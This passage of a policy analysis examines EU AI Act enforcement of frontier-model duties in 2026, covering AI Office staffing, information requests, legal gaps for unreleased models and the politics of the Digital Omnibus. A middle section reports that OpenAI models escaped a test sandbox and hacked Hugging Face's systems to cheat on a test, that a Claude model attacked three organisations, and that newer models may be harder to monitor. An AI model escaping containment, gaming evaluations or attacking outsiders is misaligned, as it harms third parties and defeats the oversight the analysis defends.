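Few people are available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in late July. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a written reply that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures of 36 and over 40 may come from different dates or ways of counting.

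Ten well-known companies develop large models: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Splitting the 36 officials equally among them would leave fewer than four for each company. The code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A team that tested one model for the code's four compulsory risks in turn would need 80 business days, or nearly four months, and the developer might have released a successor by then. Several teams could work in parallel, but then the Office could examine fewer companies at once.

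The Commission is hiring, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported around the start of enforcement. But the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more work by making it solely responsible for many AI systems that model developers build themselves.

Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 experts, most from universities, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on classifying and evaluating models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the code of practice. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

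The Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can appoint members of the panel without a further selection procedure. It must check whether an expert has had contracts with the provider under investigation, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may exclude some of the best candidates. During the drafting of the code, industry argued that few people were qualified to assess frontier models, and companies already employ many of those people as outside testers.

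The AI Office also needs to learn of problems that companies do not report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for the frontier obligations, since outsiders see at most summaries of a company's safety documents.

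Civil society groups now also have a formal role through the Act's advisory forum, which has no say in individual cases. They had complained in July 2025 that the Commission had not yet created it. The Commission appointed the forum's members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In November the forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from a Portuguese AI company.

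### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. It called each one a "Simple request for information", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that fails to answer or supplies incomplete or misleading information. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

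Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expected companies to have used the first year to check whether their models came under the rules, draft their documentation and appoint an EU representative. On this reading, the Office also expected them to have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, many of them about copyright. Early enforcement therefore covered the ordinary duties of Article 53 as well as the frontier obligations.

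In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests contained safety questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, companies were asked whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

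The code of practice requires outside evaluation, but Article 55 does not. By asking about it, the AI Office seems to be using the code as a guide to good compliance. But Virkkunen did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Meta, which refused to sign the code, had to answer this question.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They did this to cheat on the test. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

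The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the frontier obligation that applies most directly to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI signed the code, so it must examine the risks of both loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks. A company testing a model's ability to find software flaws should consider that the model might use one to escape its test environment. The AI Office could ask whether OpenAI had written such a scenario, how likely it had considered an escape, and what it had done to prevent one.

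The duty to evaluate models is also relevant, because a test that a model can cheat on does not reliably measure what the model can do. If OpenAI had used the results to choose safeguards, it might have chosen the wrong ones.

The duty to provide adequate cybersecurity fits this case less well, because it mainly protects a model and its hardware from theft and attack, and here the model carried out the attack. An AI agent can break into other companies' systems while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Still, the code calls for safeguards against a model stealing its own weights, and many of those safeguards would make any escape harder.

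OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The code gave the company five days to report the hack if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The notification does not show whether the law required a report, since a company might send one as a precaution without accepting that the Act applied.

### Models still in testing

Most of the Act's duties are designed for products that companies sell. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The European Commission explains that a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Read literally, these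 provisions mean that a model still in the laboratory has no provider and creates no duties, whatever it does there.

Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with that reading because they would achieve little if a company's responsibilities began only at launch. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may come from the development of a model as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that will cross the compute threshold can also arise long before release.

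One way to reconcile them is to read the duties as taking full effect when the company releases the model, at which point it must also answer for how it handled the risks beforehand. A company that built a dangerous model but never released it would then remain outside the Act, which would be unfortunate because the danger may be the reason it held the model back.

Under an exception in Article 2, the Act does cover testing in real-world conditions. The exception will probably not help the AI Office, even though the test ended inside another company's systems, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its models in the laboratory.

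The AI Office may find enforcement easier in this case. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the EU market when it ran the test, the exclusion for unreleased models would not apply. The exclusion could also fail to cover the second model if that model came from the same pre-training run as a released product, since the Commission would treat the two as one model. If it came from a new run, OpenAI would have a much better defence. Outsiders do not know which run it came from.

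The timing also makes a fine harder to impose, because the escape happened in July, when the duties applied but the power to fine did not. EU law generally does not permit penalties that were not in force at the time of the offence. The Commission would probably need to show that something was still wrong after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment, or that OpenAI had answered the Commission's questions badly.

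There are good reasons to exempt tests. Regulators want companies to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and a developer that risked a fine for every bad result might test less or avoid the hardest tests. University researchers also need to experiment without completing the paperwork for a commercial launch.

But these reasons apply to what happens inside the laboratory. Hugging Face was not part of the experiment and had not agreed to the risk. Tests can also be more dangerous than ordinary use, since evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. A narrower exemption could cover the results of a test while requiring the company to contain the test properly. The Digital Omnibus became law in the same month as the escape, too late to address the problem.

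### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office followed its August requests with questions about the incidents themselves. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient.

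A Commission spokesperson described the questions to the news site Rapporteur, whose report is summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

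Whether an attack has effects in the EU matters legally because, under the Act, a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market. That would be harder to prove if the attack reached only American servers. The Commission could reply that the same model might attack a European company next time, because Article 55 covers possible risks as well as actual damage.

The question about monitoring matters for future models because many safeguards depend on the developer noticing when a model starts to do something it should not. If such behaviour is harder to detect in newer models, a company cannot assume that its safeguards for the previous model will still work. The scientific panel discussed monitoring at a special meeting on 9 October, along with the loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves.

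The Commission was investigating the two companies in the ordinary sense, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported, but it had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to do so, possibly before the end of the month and otherwise in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission answered more cautiously that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

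Formal proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission can close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine, and reopen it later if, for example, a company gave misleading information or the risks from the model changed significantly. But proceedings would bring the dispute over testing closer to a decision. If the Commission fined a company for what happened during a test, the company could challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, whose ruling would guide every other developer.

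### The political response

The incidents changed what politicians demanded of the Commission. In June 2025 ministers had pressed Virkkunen to delay the Act, and she had been open to postponing parts of it. On 14 October 2026 she told an AI summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply.

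Concern about weak enforcement extended beyond the Act's usual defenders. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament's conservative ECR group, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. His question led Virkkunen to publish the AI Office's staff numbers. At the time, developers decided whether to grant access to such models. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Virkkunen replied that access would become mandatory, where necessary, from August.

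In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the leaders of the member states in the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they asked the leaders to ensure that the Act and the code were fully enforced, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if the requests for information proved insufficient. They also argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies, in reply to the claim that the Act holds them back.

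The signatories' most practical point was that the EU should build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computation they used or how a model performed in tests. The most demanding duties depend largely on these declarations. The Commission already has the legal power to check them through its evaluations, so the main obstacle is a lack of skilled staff and equipment.

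The letter's claim that AI systems had attacked European IT systems was less well supported. It may be true, but the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU, and it had not published an answer.

The Commission also renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. Virkkunen said that the EU was pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the Hugging Face hack often crossed borders and were likely to happen again. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time.

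This diplomacy could affect the two cases. Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 over laws aimed at American technology firms, and the first companies to face formal proceedings under the model rules would both be American. The Commission has a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington while it seeks an agreement there. But if it took no action after two prominent incidents, other governments would have less reason to trust it to enforce a global agreement.

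## Whether perceived overreach weakened the frontier obligations

The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 because the frontier obligations had survived three years of complaints about the AI Act. They might still be weaker than they would have been without those complaints. The argument that the Act's perceived overreach damaged them has four premises:

- many influential people thought the Act reached too far;
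- that belief built the coalition against the Act;
- the coalition's pressure reached the frontier obligations;
- without that pressure, the obligations would now be stronger.

There is plenty of evidence that critics believed the AI Act overreached and that they pressed the EU to relax it. There is much less evidence that the frontier obligations would be stronger without that belief and pressure, and the best argument that they would be concerns duties the EU never tried to add.

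### Who thought the Act went too far

Business certainly thought so. Newman (2026), in *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business*, described the deal of May 2026 as a chance for companies to shed "what many viewed as excessive regulatory burdens". The critics' best witness was Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's 2021 proposal and later left the Commission. A member of Parliament cited him, in the European Parliament's *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, as apparently having said that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". By September 2025 he wanted the EU to "stop it and undo what already applies—or change it substantially", according to an interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

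Not everyone shared this belief. Agustín Reyna, the head of the consumer organisation BEUC, called the Commission's proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" in Armangau (2025), *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Parliament's final vote on the Omnibus, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions (HaystackID, 2026), is a poor measure of opinion on the Act. Members who were content with the Act still had reasons to vote yes, because the Omnibus included the ban on nudification apps and rejecting the Omnibus would have left companies facing the August deadline without standards.

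The critics also disagreed about where the Act went too far. Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), complained mainly of excessive demands on high-risk systems. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, objected to applying one law across every sector. In his conference slides, *Simplification of EU digital laws* (2026), he blamed this horizontal scope for legal overlaps and "governance chaos". But he listed the Act's division of duties along the supply chain, including the chapter on general-purpose models, among the things that work. By contrast, Mazzini thought the sections on general-purpose models were what made the Act problematic, according to ECIPE's *Should the EU Pause Its AI Act*.

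So someone could believe strongly that the Act overreached and still want to keep the frontier obligations.

### What held the coalition together

Companies had been saying since 2023 that the Act would damage European competitiveness, and Draghi gave the argument authority in 2024. Neither their complaints nor his backing led to an amendment. In mid-2025, when it was clear that the technical standards would be late, governments began to ask for a delay. A minister could support a delay without thinking the Act went too far, as Spain's minister did.

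The European Parliament and Council gave the same reason in the final law's preamble and said the changes should not reduce the level of protection. Lawmakers have an interest in presenting a retreat as a practical adjustment, but the facts about the standards were true.

The demand to remove products from the Act permanently came from the belief that the Act covered too much, since late standards can justify only a delay. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) how this demand nearly wrecked the negotiations. She writes that Parliament wanted to exempt all twelve regulated product sectors because existing laws already covered them. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission on industry's behalf, against the wishes of his Social Democratic coalition partner. France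 and Italy then came round to Germany's position. The final deal exempted only machinery.

The belief that the Act overreached explains the attempts to change its content better than it explains the delay. The coalition had to point to the late standards to win over governments that did not object to the content.

### Demands on the frontier rules

Some of the pressure was directed at the frontier obligations. In their letter of July 2025, the executives asked for a two-year pause in the model rules. CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, welcomed the Omnibus's delay for high-risk systems. But on the day the Commission published the Omnibus, CCIA also complained that it missed the chance "to raise the outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk, as Armangau reported.

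The Commission has not raised the threshold as requested, though it can do so without reopening the law. This is revealing because raising it would have been the simplest way to appease model developers quietly.

The backlash weakened the frontier obligations only if its demands led to weaker statutory text, a weaker code of practice, weaker enforcement, or a reluctance to add duties as new risks appeared. The evidence differs for each.

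### The statute

The competitiveness backlash did not weaken the statutory duties. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* notes that even the Commission's original proposal would not have materially changed the obligations for general-purpose models, so Parliament and the Council did not have to step in late to preserve them. HaystackID writes that providers who had hoped for looser model rules "did not get their wish".

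The statute had lost more in the 2023 negotiations, when Parliament gave up the external audit, among other things. That was also a reaction to perceived overreach, but in the model rules themselves. France, Germany and Italy still wanted strict rules for high-risk uses, so their opposition to the model rules is no evidence that objections to the rules for CV-ranking tools and medical devices weakened the frontier obligations.

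### The code of practice

Industry pressure most plausibly weakened the frontier obligations in the code. Companies have less to report, the AI Office sees new models later, and fewer documents are published. The duties to evaluate models and to bring in outsiders remained but became narrower.

The general backlash does not seem to have driven the drafting. Between November 2024 and July 2025, as calls for a pause grew louder, the chairs eased the paperwork but did not steadily soften the safety requirements. They made one central requirement firmer: a company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Model developers and their associations pressed the chairs hardest on the safety chapter, and they would have had the same reasons to resist reporting duties if the Act had contained no rules on recruitment or machinery.

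Nobody outside the drafting can rule out that talk of competitiveness made the chairs more willing to cut paperwork, but the loss was modest.

### Enforcement

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the date legislators had chosen in 2024, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The original timetable also included the preceding year without enforcement, so the later backlash cannot have caused that gap.

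Resources are a greater weakness. The evaluation unit has 36 staff by Stan's figure, which is small for the task, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. But hostility to the Act does not seem to explain the shortage, since the legislators who wanted relief for business gave the AI Office more powers. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council also called for enough "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise", though they did not guarantee the money.

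A shortage of experts is a simpler explanation. Zenner says neither the EU nor Member States can "staff or fund" the Act's governance system, and Silicon Continent reports that EU officials were already struggling to recruit for AI offices in 2025.

Apart from any backlash, the breadth of the Act may also have weakened enforcement by creating more work for the Commission. Besides its new tasks on machinery and overlapping product laws, the Commission must issue guidance on monitoring high-risk systems by September 2027. Caroli warns that the deal adds to the burden on the Commission and the standards bodies. Not all of this work falls on the people who evaluate frontier models, but the same institution has to pay for it. A law with only the frontier obligations would have let the Commission concentrate its money and recruitment on them.

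### New duties

The EU has added no duties to Article 55 since 2024, although models have become far more capable and the escape of OpenAI's models exposed doubts about whether the Act covers models still in testing. The backlash probably matters most in this lack of new duties, but its effect here is also the hardest to prove, because there is no record of proposals that nobody made.

The mood in Brussels turned against new AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* notes that the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive on the evening of von der Leyen's Paris speech. By April, the Commission was in no hurry to propose more AI laws.

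Supporters of strong rules also have a reason not to ask for amendments. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* warns that amending digital laws before they apply gives influential opponents "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The same danger exists for rules that already apply. If the Commission proposed extending Article 55 to unreleased models, members of Parliament could table amendments to weaken the rest of the article. Caroli describes the current Parliament as "strongly inclined to prioritize industry's concerns". The open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 is consistent with this caution. Uuk's summary of it mentions calls for stronger enforcement and for EU support for an international Technology Stability Board that Canada had proposed, but no new duty under the Act. The signatories may have been avoiding a risky amendment, or they may have thought the existing duties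 sufficient if enforced.

The law that postponed the high-risk rules also added the ban on nudification apps, which is strong evidence against a general reluctance to legislate. Caroli attributes the ban to the wave of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Legislators will thus add a duty, even in a deregulatory law, when the harm is visible and the victims are easy to sympathise with. The Hugging Face incident was also visible, but it became public after Parliament and the Council had finished the Omnibus, so nobody yet knows whether it would have had the same effect.

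### Other causes

Four other forces pushed against the Act at the same time. Each should have left different traces.

| Cause | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that oppose any binding rule | Resistance to light or narrow rules too, and new demands after each concession | True of Meta and some lobby groups, but most leading developers signed the code's safety chapter |
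| Pressure from the US government | Concessions mainly on rules that burden American companies | The model rules survived; European manufacturers gained most |
| Late standards | Delay only where standards are missing, with the content unchanged | Fits the new dates, but not the machinery exemption or the weaker duty on AI literacy |
| A general simplification programme | Similar cuts to laws unrelated to AI | The EU delayed and cut its sustainability rules too |

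The largest change to the Act was made because standards were late. It did not affect the frontier obligations because they relied on a code, which the experts finished before the duties began. European AI companies' requests in October 2025 fit this account. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) requested a delay of 12 to 24 months because companies would need at least a year to apply the standards. Its other complaints were about vague terms in the Act and overlaps with sectoral laws, such as those on cars and medical devices.

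The simplification programme explains why the Commission was so willing to reopen a law that had just passed. HaystackID counts the digital package as the Commission's seventh of this kind. Such packages can go as far as removing most companies from a law's scope, as happened with sustainability reporting. The EU first postponed the sustainability laws, and in December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which released most of those originally covered. The AI Act has also been postponed, but without a comparable cut in scope. The Commission would have had little reason to spare the model rules if it had simply wanted to reduce every burden it could.

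American pressure explains the outcome least well. Washington's complaints concerned American technology companies, but those companies won no concessions on Article 55, and the main political fight was over German machine makers. The EU has kept pursuing international AI safety rules that the US government opposes. According to Uuk, it backed a plan led by Finland and Norway for an international monitoring body after Trump had dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". The pressure may still affect enforcement, because the Commission can give way by not opening a case.

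Companies that resist all binding rules would have lobbied against the frontier obligations whatever else the Act contained. They were behind the demands that went beyond fixing practical problems, such as CCIA's demand on the threshold. The widespread belief that the Act overreached gave them allies and a respectable argument, but these were not enough to change the statute.

### Did the high-risk rules act as a shield?

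The record is also consistent with the opposite hypothesis, that the Act's breadth protected the frontier obligations. Lobbyists, ministers and members of Parliament have limited time and influence. If a law contains a large, expensive and badly prepared set of rules for ordinary companies, critics will concentrate on those rules, and politicians can satisfy the critics without changing the rest of the law.

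Much of the evidence suggests that critics came to focus on the high-risk rules rather than on frontier models. When the talks stalled in April 2026, DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, praised Parliament and Germany for seeking relief for "Europe's industrial sectors", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. A year earlier, her association had also asked for exemptions for older AI models. Draghi had also moved from criticising the compute threshold to asking only for a pause in the high-risk rules. Those rules were meanwhile weakened. A hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely", according to Caroli, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

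However, nobody has shown that negotiators traded one set of rules for the other. The Commission's proposal had left the model duties unchanged, so there was little to trade. Caroli's account of the bargaining describes a different trade-off, in which the left in Parliament used its influence on the nudification ban and made concessions on industrial AI.

The controversy over the high-risk rules probably helped the frontier obligations by drawing attention away from them, but the obligations might have survived without it. They already applied when the Commission made its proposal, so it was too late to postpone their start. Most large developers had signed the code and built their procedures around it. Compliance also cost those developers little compared with what they spend on training.

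If the hypothesis is right, the frontier obligations will be more exposed once the high-risk rules have been settled, or cut so far that industry stops complaining.

### The case for a narrower law

If the EU had passed a law containing only the frontier obligations, it would have bound about ten companies, none of them small vendors of recruitment software. It would have needed no harmonised standards, no 27 national authorities and no certificates for medical devices. Siemens and Lufthansa would have had little reason to campaign against it, and its defenders would not have had to answer for flaws in the rules on CV screening.

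Mazzini makes a related argument but reaches a different conclusion. He told his interviewer that the EU should have filled particular holes in existing law instead of "betting on one big throw", and that he now doubted whether it should regulate AI technology at all. On that view, the frontier obligations might never have existed. Raposo is more moderate. She praises the nudification ban because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it, and she wishes they had written the rest of the Omnibus the same way. Her criticism of the compute threshold is less convincing. She objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it, but those are mostly the developers who need to know.

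Caroli defends the Act's breadth. She argues that exempting all the product sectors would have undermined the Act's horizontal structure, made the rules inconsistent across sectors, and left companies uncertain until the EU had updated each sectoral law. She called the final outcome "reasonably balanced, all things considered". However, her argument is about the high-risk rules, and it would still hold if the frontier obligations were in a separate law.

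The history of the Act gives reason to doubt that a narrow law would have avoided the backlash. In June 2023 the heads of Carrefour and Danone signed a letter that attacked the rules on foundation models in particular, although neither company was likely to train one. Businesses can oppose rules that do not bind them, because they fear higher prices or fewer products, or out of solidarity with other firms.

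The other reason is that the frontier obligations might not have passed alone. France, Germany and Italy, three of the most powerful members of the Council, opposed them in November 2023. They gave way within a month in a negotiation over the whole Act, which they did not want to lose. They could have held out against a separate bill on models without risking anything else they cared about.

### Frontier-only laws in the United States

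American states have tried the narrow approach. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a cost of over $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to be able to shut a model down, hire an auditor every year and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The bill contained no rules on hiring, education or machinery.

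California's SB 1047 met the same opposition as the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, though very few of these could have afforded a model above the bill's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly on the grounds that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He was asking for something closer to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, the part of the Act that European critics disliked most.

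California then passed a lighter law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after securing amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU frontier obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Main duties: developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
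| Outside scrutiny | Annual audit | Company discloses how far it used outside evaluators | Much the same as SB 53 | Outside evaluation under the code |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Start date of 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |

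A narrow frontier law can pass, as California's SB 53 did with Anthropic's support, and it took effect on schedule. But California first had to drop the audit requirement, the duty to hold back dangerous models and most of the penalties. A company with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California. The broad European law has kept stronger frontier obligations than either of the narrow American laws.

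SB 53 goes further than the AI Act in one respect, by requiring large developers to regularly give California officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This gives the state some information about models before their release, when it is unclear whether the AI Act applies.

Colorado passed a separate law on high-risk AI in 2024, covering uses such as hiring. In August 2025 it postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. US legislators therefore delayed a high-risk law but let an unrelated frontier law start on time. The EU reached the same result with both sets of rules in one act, which suggests that combining them mattered less than either the overreach argument or the shield hypothesis assumes. Three states are a small sample, and their politics differ from Europe's.

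A narrow scope has not made the American laws safe either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he has sought a federal law to override them.

### Wait, or regulate less

Some critics conclude that the EU should have waited. In his September 2025 interview, Mazzini said, "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created." According to Silicon Continent, ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from settling its position on the original proposal, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to a nearly finished text instead of starting a separate process. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) gives a technical reason for caution, arguing that product-safety law works when a product has one purpose whose risks someone can assess, and that a general-purpose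 model has no such purpose.

Waiting to regulate models in a separate law would have delayed the Commission's powers over them. The Act took about 40 months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, a law begun in January 2024 would have entered into force around May 2027, and only if it had survived the politics of 2025. The Commission could not have used it to question OpenAI or Anthropic about the incidents of summer 2026. The EU did wait in one respect, by leaving the details of Article 55 to a code that it can revise without legislation.

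Haste is also a poor explanation for the problems with the high-risk categories, the part of the Act that caused the most trouble. As Silicon Continent concedes, these categories date from before the rush over ChatGPT. The EU had over three years to prepare them and still did not finish the standards that companies need, so more time alone is not enough.

Others conclude that the EU should have passed a narrower law. For frontier safety, this argument has some merit, mostly because a smaller law would have been easier to staff and explain. But it would have left out people whom the broad law was meant to protect. If a CV tool rejects a job applicant because of her age, testing whether the underlying model can build a weapon does not help her. The EU could have protected her in a separate law, but that law would have faced the same late standards and the same opponents, without the urgency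 that frontier models gave to the 2023 negotiations.
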